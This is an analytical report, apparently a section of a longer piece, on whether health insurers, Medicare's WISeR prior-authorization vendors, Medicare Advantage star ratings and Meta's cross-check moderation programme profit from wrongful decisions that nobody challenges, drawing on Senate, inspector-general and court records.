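The Senate staff found that a lead medical director at Humana revised the company's denial letter templates in late 2019 with appeals in mind. The templates were for refusing stays in rehabilitation facilities and long-term acute care hospitals, which treat patients with complex needs over long periods. The director called the changes "important for denial purposes" and wrote that the criteria for long-term hospitals were among the main reasons Humana could defend its denials on appeal.

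The letters themselves are weaker evidence of evasive use than this suggests. The staff acknowledge that the changes generally made the letters easier to understand and that the letters stated Medicare's criteria accurately. Accurate criteria show patients what they need to prove. An insurer that wanted to be fair would write much the same letter, and it would also hope that its denials were upheld on appeal.

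Humana's denial rate for requests for care in long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022. In late 2021, it trained more than 100 reviewers on these requests, with material that stressed the cost of the care and suggested ways to explain a denial. The staff think the training contributed to the rise. The comparison with 2020 exaggerates the change, because Humana relaxed its requirements during the pandemic. Its 2022 rate was 7% above its 2019 rate.

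### Cigna's assumption that 5% of patients would appeal

An insurer doesn't need to predict who will appeal if it knows that very few people will. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, an investigative news service, reported that Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to help them reject claims in bulk. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied payment for 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal spreadsheets that ProPublica obtained.

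Maya Miller, one of the reporters, told PBS about a Cigna presentation on whether to add another test to the system. The test checks the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. In weighing the costs and benefits, Cigna assumed that only 5% of patients would appeal.

Even if every appeal succeeded, the insurer would keep 95% of the money it had refused to pay, minus the cost of handling the appeals. Cigna's forecast was about a group of patients, and Miller did not describe the company ranking individuals by how likely they were to object.

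The assumption doesn't prove that Cigna expected to deny valid claims, because any insurer estimating the savings from a new rule, even a good one, has to subtract the denials it will lose on appeal. The calculation becomes objectionable if the insurer counts the other 95% as savings without checking how many of those patients were entitled to payment.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. In a letter to the company, members of Congress noted that Medicare Advantage insurers overturn roughly 80% of appealed denials. They argued that if Cigna's commercial plans had a similar rate, its customers were paying for care that their insurance should cover. Like Potter's estimate, this argument applies the overturn rate to denials that nobody appealed.

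### Nursing-facility denials in 2024

The best recent figures on what happens after a denial come from the inspector general of the US health department. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities that 19 insurers handled in June 2024. These insurers cover about 86% of people in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for post-acute and long-term care.

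The insurers refused 12% of the requests, or about 120 of every 1,000. At the 18% appeal rate and 95% overturn rate given earlier, patients appealed about 22 of these refusals and won all but one. The other 98 went unexamined. Between 17% and 99% of the refusals were wrongful, by the formula from the first section.

naviHealth handled half of all the requests. It refused 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that did the work themselves and 9% for other contractors. When patients appealed naviHealth's refusals, the insurers reversed 97%. UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the nursing-facility denials that its members appealed, as Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) pointed out in a letter to its chief executive that July.

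An insurer that reverses 99.7% of appealed denials hardly distinguishes between strong and weak appeals. Almost every member who was refused a place and appealed got one, so the decision to appeal mattered far more than the details of the case. Predicting who will appeal would be most valuable to an insurer that wanted to save money under these conditions, because a prediction of whose appeal would succeed would be nearly the same for everyone.

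The figures do not show that any insurer used such a forecast, and the appeal rate is some evidence against it. An insurer that accurately predicted who would not appeal, and denied only those people, would receive very few appeals. Nursing-facility patients appealed 18% of their denials, compared with 11.5% for all Medicare Advantage denials that year. The pattern looks more like an insurer that denies many requests with little regard for who made them, then reverses the denial for anyone who appeals.

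That pattern could be a deliberate strategy. Conceding quickly can make a denial profitable even when the patient will almost certainly appeal, as in the previous section's example. The pattern could also come from incomplete requests. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, said the inspector general had left out the context of the denials, including missing documents and other administrative reasons, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. CVS told Becker's that it reviews requests promptly and offers a clear appeals process.

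Both explanations are harder to apply to other kinds of post-acute care. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, puts the overturn rate for long-term acute care hospitals at only 36%. Becker's reports a rate of 43% for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where patients receive more intensive therapy. If insurers simply gave in to avoid outside review, they would presumably do so in these cases too. If missing documents were the main problem, hospitals would have to leave them out much more often when sending patients to nursing facilities, and it's unclear why they would. Cost may be part of the answer, since long-term hospitals are the most expensive kind of post-acute care and conceding there costs the insurer more. First reviews of nursing-facility requests may also just be worse.

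The 19 insurers' refusal rates for nursing facilities ranged from 0.4% to 23%. For inpatient rehabilitation, UnitedHealth refused 66% of requests, while the 16 insurers outside the top three refused 41%. Differences this large suggest that insurers apply the same Medicare criteria differently or receive different kinds of requests. The inspector general could not explain the differences.

The insurers and their contractors also refused 40% of requests from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. Evasive use would produce this sort of gap, since many nursing-home residents are frail and may struggle to appeal. However, residents already have some care on site, so a reviewer may reasonably ask whether they need the more intensive kind. The inspector general's published summary does not give separate appeal rates for residents. Without those rates and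 a review of the unappealed cases, the gap is a reason to investigate but little evidence of evasive use.

The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators collect data on every request and address the causes of so many reversals. The administrators neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. In their letter, the senators asked UnitedHealthcare for its records, including how often patients who win an appeal are later denied much the same care.

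Repeated denials can end a patient's stay even if every appeal the patient files succeeds. If a patient has a 70% chance of appealing each new denial and always wins, the chance that the patient is still in the facility after four denials is only 24%. Across many such cases, the insurer would have a 100% overturn rate on appeal but would still have ended most of the stays.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

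The best-known lawsuit over AI and insurance denials also involves naviHealth. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) follows the case up to late September.

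The software in dispute, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million earlier patients and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a facility. Neither side says it predicts appeals. In the *Amended Complaint* (2024), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth kept using a model with a 90% error rate because the company knew that only about 0.2% of policyholders would appeal. They say it was counting on patients to be too ill, too poorly informed or too short of money to fight. Plaintiffs suing Humana, which also hired naviHealth, make almost the same allegation in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024).

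Potter notes that the 90% is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, so it isn't an error rate for all denials. The 0.2% appeal rate is far below the 18% that the inspector general found for refused nursing-facility admissions. The two figures may cover different decisions, because much of the lawsuit is about ending stays that had already begun. Even so, 0.2% is a doubtful guide to how often patients in post-acute care appeal.

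In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group states that appeals were made on behalf of Lokken, the lead plaintiff, and admits that it did not cover the care he received after its denial. It denies the allegation about the low appeal rate outright.

UnitedHealth's main defence is that people make the decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that naviHealth's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, may approve care but may not deny it. When a coordinator can't tell whether a patient qualifies, one of about 122 physicians reviews the file and decides. The company's lawyers say that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. They say the software helps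 families and staff prepare for discharge, for example by arranging care at home in good time.

According to the same filing, coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they will check whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although each coordinator has the final say over the schedule. A forecast could therefore affect when ending coverage is considered, even if a physician always makes the decision. The Senate subcommittee describes a patient for whom the software projected 16.6 days of care in June 2019. According to the patient's lawyer, the denial arrived on day 17. One case proves little, since a reasonably accurate forecast will often match the day a patient is ready to leave.

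Potter also cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the projected length. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. If that is accurate, coordinators had a reason unrelated to the patient to follow the software, and a physician's signature would not remove that pressure.

UnitedHealth and Senate staff disagree about when naviHealth began managing post-acute care for the company's Medicare Advantage plans. UnitedHealth says naviHealth started managing some of this care in July 2019, while Senate staff place the handover in 2021 and call 2022 the first full year. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022. On the Senate staff's dates, the increase closely follows naviHealth's arrival. If UnitedHealth's date is right, naviHealth was there well before most of the increase, and its arrival alone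 explains less of it.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He left two claims based on the insurance contract. UnitedHealthcare had told members in writing that clinical staff and physicians would decide on their care, and the court will have to determine whether it kept that promise.

The plaintiffs then asked for a wide range of internal documents, and UnitedHealth objected to much of the request as a fishing expedition. A magistrate judge mostly sided with the plaintiffs in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of March 9. She granted at least part of what they wanted in six of the seven categories, according to Becker's' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. UnitedHealth has to produce documents about:

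- why naviHealth developed nH Predict, what benefits it expected, and whether it designed the software to take over from physicians;
- the purchase of naviHealth, where they concern post-acute claims or projected savings on them;
- how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations on post-acute care;
- the work of its internal AI Review Board on nH Predict.

She did not make the company hand over the software's source code, rules or data. She also declined to decide whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and left that for later in the case.

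Without the code and data, the plaintiffs will find it harder to check what information the software uses. But the documents on goals and projected savings could show whether anyone at UnitedHealth counted on patients not to appeal, as Cigna did in its presentation. The case could still end without settling anything about appeals, because the plaintiffs can win by proving that software replaced the promised physicians.

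In the summer of 2026, the two sides were arguing about what members had paid for their insurance. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs say that members paid too much because they did not get the human review they had been promised. UnitedHealth wanted to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, a rule that can block lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The court had given the plaintiffs until September 14 to submit expert evidence on whether the case can go ahead as a class action for all affected members. In its answer on September 4, UnitedHealth Group noted that no court had yet certified a class.

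When Medicare coverage for a nursing-facility stay is about to end, the patient receives a standard notice, and a detailed explanation follows only if the patient appeals, as UnitedHealth Group points out in its February filing. Medicare regulates both documents, so this isn't one insurer's tactic. Patients therefore have to decide whether to appeal before they have seen the full reasons for ending coverage, which matters whoever wins the case.

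### The claim that insurers pick out people who will not appeal

Jennifer Oliva, a law professor who studies coverage algorithms, goes further than the plaintiffs and argues that insurers single out patients who are unlikely to appeal. This would be the plainest form of evasive use, and the formula in the previous section shows why insurers would profit from it.

The documents from the three Medicare Advantage insurers do not show that any of them estimated individual patients' chances of appealing and changed decisions as a result. Supporting Oliva's claim would require evidence that an insurer did both. The documents show that UnitedHealthcare discussed flagging likely appeals and that CVS planned to forecast the number of appeals. Cigna's reported assumption applied to everyone who took a test, as a group.

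For now, the claim rests on incentives and on the general pattern of denials, which has simpler explanations. But it has not been refuted. The Senate staff mostly studied three companies and one kind of care in the years up to 2022, and they said their investigation of predictive technology was continuing. An insurer could also reach the same result without a variable called "likely to appeal" if its model used age, illness or address and those happened to predict who gives up.

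### Injury and property claims

Actuaries in car, liability and property insurance are more open about forecasting challenges. They discuss models that predict whether a claimant will hire a lawyer or sue, as in the slides by Lettofsky and Gross described in the previous section. The subject is less sensitive there because lawsuits are an ordinary business cost. A claims department has to set money aside for them and give the difficult files to experienced staff, as Zurich did with its injury claims. An insurer can do both without changing what it offers claimants.

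The forecast becomes a problem when it affects the offer. Suppose a careless driver injures Ruth and Daniel in the same crash. Their injuries are identical, and a fair settlement for each would be $20,000. The driver's insurer predicts that Ruth will hire a lawyer. If she does, she will get the $20,000 but keep only about $13,300 after paying a third in fees, and the insurer will pay the $20,000 plus $3,000 for its own lawyers.

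The insurer therefore calls Ruth in the first week and offers her $15,000. She ends up about $1,700 better off than she would have been with a lawyer, and the insurer saves $8,000, but she receives $5,000 less than her claim is worth. Daniel is unlikely to hire a lawyer and needs money for rent, so the insurer's model predicts that he will take $9,000. The insurer offers him that amount, and he accepts. The two claims have the same merits, but the payments differ by $6,000 because of what the insurer expects each person to do.

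Birny Birnbaum's Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer advocacy group, alleges that insurers base settlement offers on what a claimant will accept. EIOPA's experts wanted insurers barred from the practice but did not document a case of it. An insurer's use of a litigation model doesn't prove Birnbaum's charge either, because the insurer may use it only to set reserves and assign staff. The missing evidence is a file, a manual or a set of payments showing that the prediction lowered someone's offer.

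An insurer could argue that every settlement is a negotiation, since no formula gives the one correct price for a painful shoulder. This argument has some merit when the claimant is a stranger whom the insurer's customer has injured, because the stranger is on the other side of a dispute and can be expected to bargain. It is much weaker when a policyholder claims for a burnt kitchen under a policy that promises to pay for repairs, because the owner's tiredness or lack of cash doesn't lower the cost of replacing the kitchen.

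Settlements also leave less evidence than health insurance denials. A patient who loses an appeal still has a denial letter. A claimant who accepts a low offer usually signs away the right to ask for more, and the insurer's records show only a claim that closed quickly without a dispute. If Daniel's $9,000 settlement is included in the data for the next model, it will count as a successful prediction.

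## Do payment rules and ratings reward decisions that nobody challenges?

A payment rule or quality rating can also count an unchallenged decision as correct. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has two schemes with this weakness. It pays technology companies for refusing requests for treatment unless a challenge to the refusal succeeds, and it rates private Medicare plans on how often an independent reviewer agrees with their denials.

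### Technology companies as reviewers

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required doctors to ask for approval before treating patients. In January 2026, CMS started to change this with a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR. It covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and CMS plans to run it until the end of 2031. It applies to 13 services, including spinal injections for back pain, that the government considers prone to fraud or misuse, according to Tahir's *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026).

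One of the patients affected is Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For several years he had driven two and a half hours each quarter for an injection. On one of these trips, in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval first, so he had to come back about a month later. His clinic then asked him to make a third trip to fill out a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone. His case shows how a little extra paperwork can make a patient stop seeking treatment, though Tahir doesn't report that anyone refused it.

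CMS assigned one company, or vendor, to each state. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask the vendor for approval before treating the patient, and the vendor should normally answer within three days. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but the vendor then reviews the claim before Medicare pays it.

If the vendor refuses a request, the doctor can resubmit it any number of times and ask to speak to one of the vendor's clinicians. The doctor can't appeal yet, because Medicare's appeal rights apply only to denied claims. To appeal, the doctor has to treat the patient anyway, bill Medicare and wait for the claim to be denied. Many doctors may not want to provide an expensive treatment on those terms, and otherwise they can only resubmit the request to the vendor that refused it.

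### What a vendor earns from a refusal

The participant guide gives a formula for the vendor's payment when it refuses a request:

**payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier**

The regional benchmark is an estimate of what Medicare saves when the treatment does not go ahead. CMS usually calculates it from the average amount Medicare paid for visits involving that treatment in the same state over the previous 12 months. The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without the pilot. It equals the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare's existing contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. The quality multiplier depends on the vendor's score for accuracy, timeliness and other measures.

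Suppose a treatment has a benchmark of $10,000 and a discount of 10%.

| What happens to the request | Vendor's payment |
|---|---|
| The vendor approves it | $0 |
| The vendor refuses it, and its quality score is 85% or higher | $2,250 |
| The vendor refuses it, and its quality score is 60–84% | $2,137.50 |
| The vendor refuses it, and its quality score is below 60% | $2,025 |
| The vendor refuses it, but a resubmission within 120 days or an appeal succeeds | $0 |

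Some reports put the vendors' share at up to 20% of the savings, but the guide sets it at 25% before the quality adjustment. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025, so the lower figure may come from earlier terms. Medicare instead pays its regular regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, as Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts*, a Newsweek article from November 2026.

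CMS waits at least 120 days after each quarter ends before it settles the vendor's payments, which gives doctors time to resubmit. If an appeal succeeds later, CMS takes the payment back. But a request that the same doctor sends after the 120 days counts as new, so the vendor can approve it and still keep its payment for the earlier refusal.

The vendor appears to qualify for a second payment if it also refuses the new request. This seems to conflict with CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a summary that says vendors receive only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. The summary may not cover requests made after the deadline.

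### Who is most profitable to refuse

Suppose Ruth and Daniel, the patients with equally strong claims from the earlier example, are in traditional Medicare and both need this $10,000 treatment. As before, the chance of a challenge is 90% for Ruth and 5% for Daniel, and a challenge would succeed 95% of the time. On average, the vendor would keep about $326 from refusing Ruth's request and $2,143 from refusing Daniel's. It would earn nothing from approving either request.

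The earlier payoff formula applies to an insurer that must pay for the treatment when it loses a challenge. A WISeR vendor never pays for treatment, so when it loses, it is out only its fee and the expense of reviewing the case again. If that review costs $100 per challenge, refusing Ruth still earns the vendor about $236 on average. The vendor would profit from refusing both patients, so it would not need to predict which of them will object.

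A forecast becomes useful when challenges are expensive. If a doctor resubmits several times and insists on speaking to a specialist, handling the case might cost the vendor $500. The vendor would then lose about $124 on average by refusing Ruth, but would still make $2,118 by refusing Daniel. A forecast would also help a vendor that worried that too many refusals would draw attention, because the vendor could limit its refusals to cases that nobody was likely to contest.

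Doctors' offices, rather than patients, usually submit these requests, so a vendor would mostly want to know which offices give up. It could learn this from its own records of who resubmits. But nobody has reported evidence that a WISeR vendor forecasts resubmissions or appeals, and little is known about the vendors' software.

The exemption rules also affect the vendor's incentive to refuse requests. A practice that submits at least 10 requests in an assessment period and gets 90% of them approved can stop asking for approval. The vendor then loses the chance to earn fees from that practice but saves the cost of reviewing its requests. Extra refusals that keep a practice from qualifying therefore benefit the vendor only if those fees would exceed the review costs.

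At least one vendor planned to approve requests that it could have earned money by refusing. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, told CMS that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Innovaccer said this was its only remaining option because CMS would not delay the start. It could hardly have refused every request instead, because a clinician has to review each refusal.

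### Do the safeguards cover uncontested refusals?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the pilot. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that EFF published in September, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) describes over 800 more that it released in October. EFF argues that the payment method gives vendors a financial reason to deny care and that CMS's safeguards do little to offset it.

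CMS relies first on clinician review. A licensed clinician must confirm that a request fails Medicare's criteria before the vendor refuses it on medical grounds. This protects Daniel as much as Ruth because neither has to object. But the clinician works for the company that earns the fee, and EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence the people who check them.

CMS also argues that not paying for resubmissions encourages vendors to get the decision right the first time, because they bear the cost of every repeat review. The same is true of losing the fee on appeal. Under both measures, vendors lose money when they refuse a doctor who keeps trying, but not when the doctor gives up. The measures therefore protect Ruth far better than Daniel, and they would also make it worthwhile for a vendor to predict whether a doctor will persist.

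**Audits** can reveal a wrongful refusal even if nobody contested it, and CMS says it will regularly check whether vendors' decisions meet Medicare's criteria. But as EFF points out, a low quality score reduces a vendor's pay by only 5–10%.

Suppose a vendor with a top score refuses 100 requests like the one above and earns $225,000. If it wrongly refuses another 12 and falls to the lowest score, it receives less for every refusal but earns $226,800 in total, provided that nobody successfully challenges any of the refusals.

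The stronger deterrent is the threat of losing payments or the contract. CMS can demand a plan to correct poor performance, withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. Early in the pilot, between January and March 2026, it sent warnings or requests for information to four of the six vendors, according to Hanson. It told Innovaccer, whose online portal was still not working, that it would lose payments if it missed more deadlines.

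CMS told Virtix Health, the vendor for Washington, that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete decision letters and about "denial patterns that raise questions". The released records show that Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months. Virtix and one other vendor together refused over 20,000. We can't tell from these numbers how many refusals were wrongful, because CMS chose services it thought doctors overused, and vendors may also refuse a request because of a technical error or missing documents. CMS warned Virtix after receiving complaints, so the warning isn't evidence that CMS would have noticed the problem if doctors had kept quiet.

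Some of the failures, such as the blank letters, made refusals harder to challenge, whatever caused them. In late February CMS wrote to Zyter, the vendor for Arizona, after learning that the company had not sent doctors or patients any decision letters. A letter that arrives weeks after the decision also leaves the doctor with less of the 120 days in which a successful resubmission would cancel the vendor's fee.

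Zyter blamed a rushed start and technical faults that it said did not affect its clinical reviews. The letters that Hanson describes contain no sign that a vendor held back notices to prevent challenges. The delays also affected undecided requests, one of which had gone unanswered for 83 days, and a vendor earns nothing by leaving a request undecided.

Congress may end the WISeR pilot before anyone can measure how well the audits work. In June 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would bar federal spending on the pilot, but the bill stalled. In July the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. The temporary spending law that left the pilot running expires on December 11, 2026.

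### The star rating for appeals

CMS uses a gentler incentive for Medicare Advantage, rating the private plans from one to five stars. Insurers especially want at least four stars because that brings higher bonus payments, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive. One measure behind the rating, Reviewing Appeals Decisions, covers appeals that reach Medicare's independent reviewer. A plan scores well on this measure if the reviewer usually agrees with its decisions.

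This reviewer sees only the denials that a plan upholds on appeal, so a denial doesn't lower the plan's score if nobody appeals it or if the plan reverses it at the first appeal. A plan can therefore deny many valid requests without lowering its score, as long as it reverses each denial that someone appeals.

For example, imagine two plans that each deny 1,000 requests and receive 100 appeals. Most of the first plan's denials are wrongful, but it reviews every appeal carefully. The second plan makes far fewer wrongful denials but never reverses one on appeal. Suppose the reviewer decides every case correctly and wrongful denials are as common among the appealed denials as among the rest.

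| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 800 | 100 |
| Wrongful denials that patients appeal | 80 | 10 |
| Denials the plan reverses itself | 79 | 0 |
| Cases sent to the independent reviewer | 21 | 100 |
| Cases in which the reviewer agrees with the plan | 20 | 90 |
| Score | 95% | 90% |
| Wrongful denials left in place | 720 | 90 |

The first plan gets the better score even though it leaves eight times as many wrongful denials in place. The measure helps patients who appeal, since it gives plans a reason to correct those patients' cases quickly. But it also rewards plans for correcting cases selectively, and it gives them no credit for making the right decision at the start.

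This incentive could help explain why insurers reversed 95% of the nursing-facility denials that patients appealed, though not why they reversed far fewer denials of long-term hospital care.

A plan can also protect its score by keeping appeals out of the process. The American College of Physician Advisors, an association of doctors who handle coverage disputes daily, described what its members had seen in 2024 in its *Comment on CMS 4212-P* (2025). It wrote that some plans protected their scores by properly reversing denials on appeal. More commonly, it wrote, plans wrongly told patients that they could not appeal certain decisions about hospital care, including changes from inpatient to outpatient status, and then declined to process their appeals.

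If the association is right about the motive, insurers used the rules evasively, although they didn't need a forecast to do so. The association's letter reports members' impressions and does not name the plans or count the cases. CMS independently confirmed part of the account, writing in a passage the association quotes that many insurers had been "misapplying the regulation and improperly denying enrollees appeal access". Many patients never received notice that their status had changed. However, CMS described the problem as confusion over the rules, and the quoted passages don't link it to the ratings. In April 2025, CMS (2025) announced a rule to close loopholes in Medicare Advantage appeals.

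### Why CMS is dropping the measure

In April 2026 CMS decided to remove Reviewing Appeals Decisions from the ratings, starting with those for 2029. It also dropped a measure of how promptly plans handle appeals. PQA's *Medicare Program; Contract Year 2027 and Certain Contract Year 2026 Policy* (2026), a summary that follows the text of the rule closely, sets out the agency's reasons for cutting these and several other measures:

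- Plans now score so high on many of them that the results say little about which plan is better.
- Some of the measures rest on few cases, so a small change can move a plan's rating a long way.
- CMS considers administrative measures more useful for checking whether plans follow the rules than for rating quality.
- It wants the ratings to focus on clinical care, health outcomes and patients' experience.

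The average score on Reviewing Appeals Decisions rose from 88% in 2015 to 95% in 2025, according to the Paragon Health Institute, a health policy think tank. The first plan in the example also scored 95%, so a high average doesn't show that plans make good decisions. It could equally mean that plans have learned to give in before a case reaches the reviewer, or that they have stopped some patients from appealing.

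A lawsuit over the ratings gives some support to the concern about small numbers. The insurer Alignment disputed the independent reviewer's rulings on two of its appeals, and the government defended both rulings in its *Defendants Response re Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). The problem gets worse when a plan reverses more of its own denials, because it then sends fewer cases to the reviewer and each ruling counts for more.

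CMS will keep publishing the scores separately and says it will keep monitoring plans' performance. The American College of Physician Advisors wanted the measure to stay in the ratings, arguing that plans attend to appeals when money depends on them. This is hard to reconcile with its own account of 2024, which suggests that the money also led some plans to block appeals. To address this, the College proposed improving the measures of complaints and comparing complaints with appeal outcomes, which might expose a plan that turned appeals away.

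Until the change takes effect, the measure still has some influence on payments. CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures* gives it a weight of 2, compared with 5 for the measure of a health plan's overall improvement. It is one of up to 43 measures for plans with drug coverage, according to CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Star Ratings* (2026), so it will matter most to plans just above or below a cut-off. The 2027 ratings affect bonuses for 2028. The law firm Reed Smith's *CMS makes structural changes to star ratings system for Medicare Advantage* shows that the removal begins with plans' performance in 2027, so appeals from 2026 should be the last to count.

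A court case has already weakened the incentive. In May 2026 a federal court in Georgia ruled in favour of Clover, an insurer that had challenged its rating. The court found that CMS had unlawfully used 20 measures, according to a brief in another insurer's lawsuit, Elevance Health's *Plaintiffs Reply re Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). CMS then recalculated the ratings behind the 2027 bonuses, leaving out both measures of appeals and many other measures. Plans could benefit from a higher result but not lose from a lower one, as Mulcahy, Duran and colleagues (2026) told insurers in *Update to 2027 Quality Bonus Payment Determinations*. Other insurers' lawsuits over the ratings were continuing in December, according to Healthcare Dive's *Tracking Medicare Advantage star ratings lawsuits* (2026).

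Once the measure is gone, a plan will have less reason to tell patients that they can't appeal, and less reason to reverse a bad denial before the independent reviewer sees it. Its bonus will no longer depend on whether that reviewer agrees with its decisions.

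## Do online platforms shape moderation around expected complaints?

An online platform earns no fee for taking down a post, so it usually gains less from a wrongful removal than an insurer does from a wrongful denial. But some users can cause far more trouble than others when a platform makes a mistake. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gives many of these users extra protection through a programme called cross-check. Cross-check is the best documented case of a platform adjusting its moderation to the trouble it expects, although published accounts don't mention any forecast of who will appeal.

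### From a flagged post to an appeal

On Facebook and Instagram, software checks posts for possible violations, and users can report posts that it misses. The software removes some posts itself and sends less obvious cases to human reviewers. Around 2022, Meta was trying to enforce its rules about 100 million times a day. At that volume, even 99% accuracy would mean a million mistakes daily, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* (December 2022). Meta created the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company.

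A user whose post Meta removes can usually ask the company to review the decision, and can then appeal to the Oversight Board, which accepts very few cases. Users in the European Union can also go to an outside dispute body or to court.

The outcome of a review can affect later decisions. Meta uses its reviewers' decisions to improve its software, and it gives extra review to some users whose posts it has often removed by mistake. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, suggests that platforms could also benefit from using patterns in outside rulings to adjust how readily their software acts, but it doesn't report a platform doing this. In each case, the platform learns most about the mistakes that somebody contested.

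Wrongful removals also have little effect on Meta's main public measure of its moderation, which is the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. The Board warned that relying on this measure could encourage Meta to automate more removals without doing enough to prevent mistakes.

### Extra care for people who can reach an executive

Meta started cross-check in 2013. By October 2021, its lists covered about 660,000 users, pages and other accounts, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. Meta generally removes a post as soon as its systems decide that it breaks the rules, but if the user is on a cross-check list, the post stays up while staff check it again.

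A regional team reviews a listed user's post first. If it agrees that the post breaks the rules, a more specialised team reviews the post and can apply exceptions that most reviewers can't, such as one for newsworthy content. When the Board made its inquiries, only about one flagged item in 10,000 reached reviewers who could apply them. Difficult cases can then go to legal and public policy staff, and finally to senior executives. The post can go through five reviews before Meta removes it, but the process ends if any reviewer clears it.

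The lists include politicians, journalists and human rights defenders, as well as celebrities and major advertisers. When choosing whom to include, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake. It gave the highest severity rating to mistakes that might reach the chief executive. The Oversight Board concluded that a key purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could contact top executives or create a public controversy.

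This is selective correction, but Meta selects users by how much trouble their complaints would cause rather than by how likely they are to complain. In the earlier payoff formula, listed users have a high *c* or *k*, whatever their *a*. A shopkeeper who appeals every removal would not get on a list for that alone.

Platforms have a reasonable case for taking more care with prominent accounts, because wrongly removing a post can deprive millions of followers of it. Meta also told the Board that cross-check protects journalists in war zones and people who share hateful messages in order to condemn them. But while a dedicated team made sure that eligible government officials were on the lists, and businesses could qualify through their spending or the revenue they generated, Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists and human rights defenders. The United States and Canada accounted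 for 42% of the posts that went through list-based review, though only 9% of Facebook's monthly users lived there. Meta earned about twelve times as much per person in those two countries as in the Asia-Pacific region.

Users on the lists also benefit from slow reviews when their posts break the rules. List-based reviews took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One post waited 222 days. Since most people see a post soon after it appears, a late removal does little to limit its audience.

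A platform can avoid trouble by being too generous to someone who would fight back, like the insurer that pays Ruth $400 she isn't owed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that the footballer Neymar had posted intimate images of another person without that person's consent. An internal Meta review found that the video had 56 million views before the company removed it. Meta told the Oversight Board that the normal penalty was to disable the account, but that it had only removed the content.

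The lists prevented many wrongful removals. Over about a year, the share of first decisions that list-based reviewers reversed ranged from 30% to 90%. However, Meta gave the Board no evidence that it checked whether these reversals were correct. It told the Board that it generally considered wrongful removals worse than extra views of rule-breaking posts, "due to the perception of censorship". A reviewer who cleared a rule-breaking post to avoid a dispute would have raised the reversal rate, which Meta treated as a measure of success.

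In May and June 2022, an average of 35% of the content in Meta's cross-check system could not go to the Oversight Board for outside review. That may have kept some of the most important cases from the Board, since users on the cross-check list have some of the largest audiences on Facebook and Instagram. The Board did not find that Meta had arranged this to avoid its rulings, and Meta's appeal options were inconsistent for other content too.

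### Predicting mistakes instead of complaints

In 2021, Meta added a second form of cross-check, General Secondary Review, and by early 2022 it covered every user. A program called the cross-check ranker scores posts that Meta is about to act against. The score depends on:

- how sensitive the topic is;
- how severe the penalty would be;
- how likely the decision is to be a mistake;
- how many people the post will probably reach;
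- how sensitive the person or organisation that posted it is.

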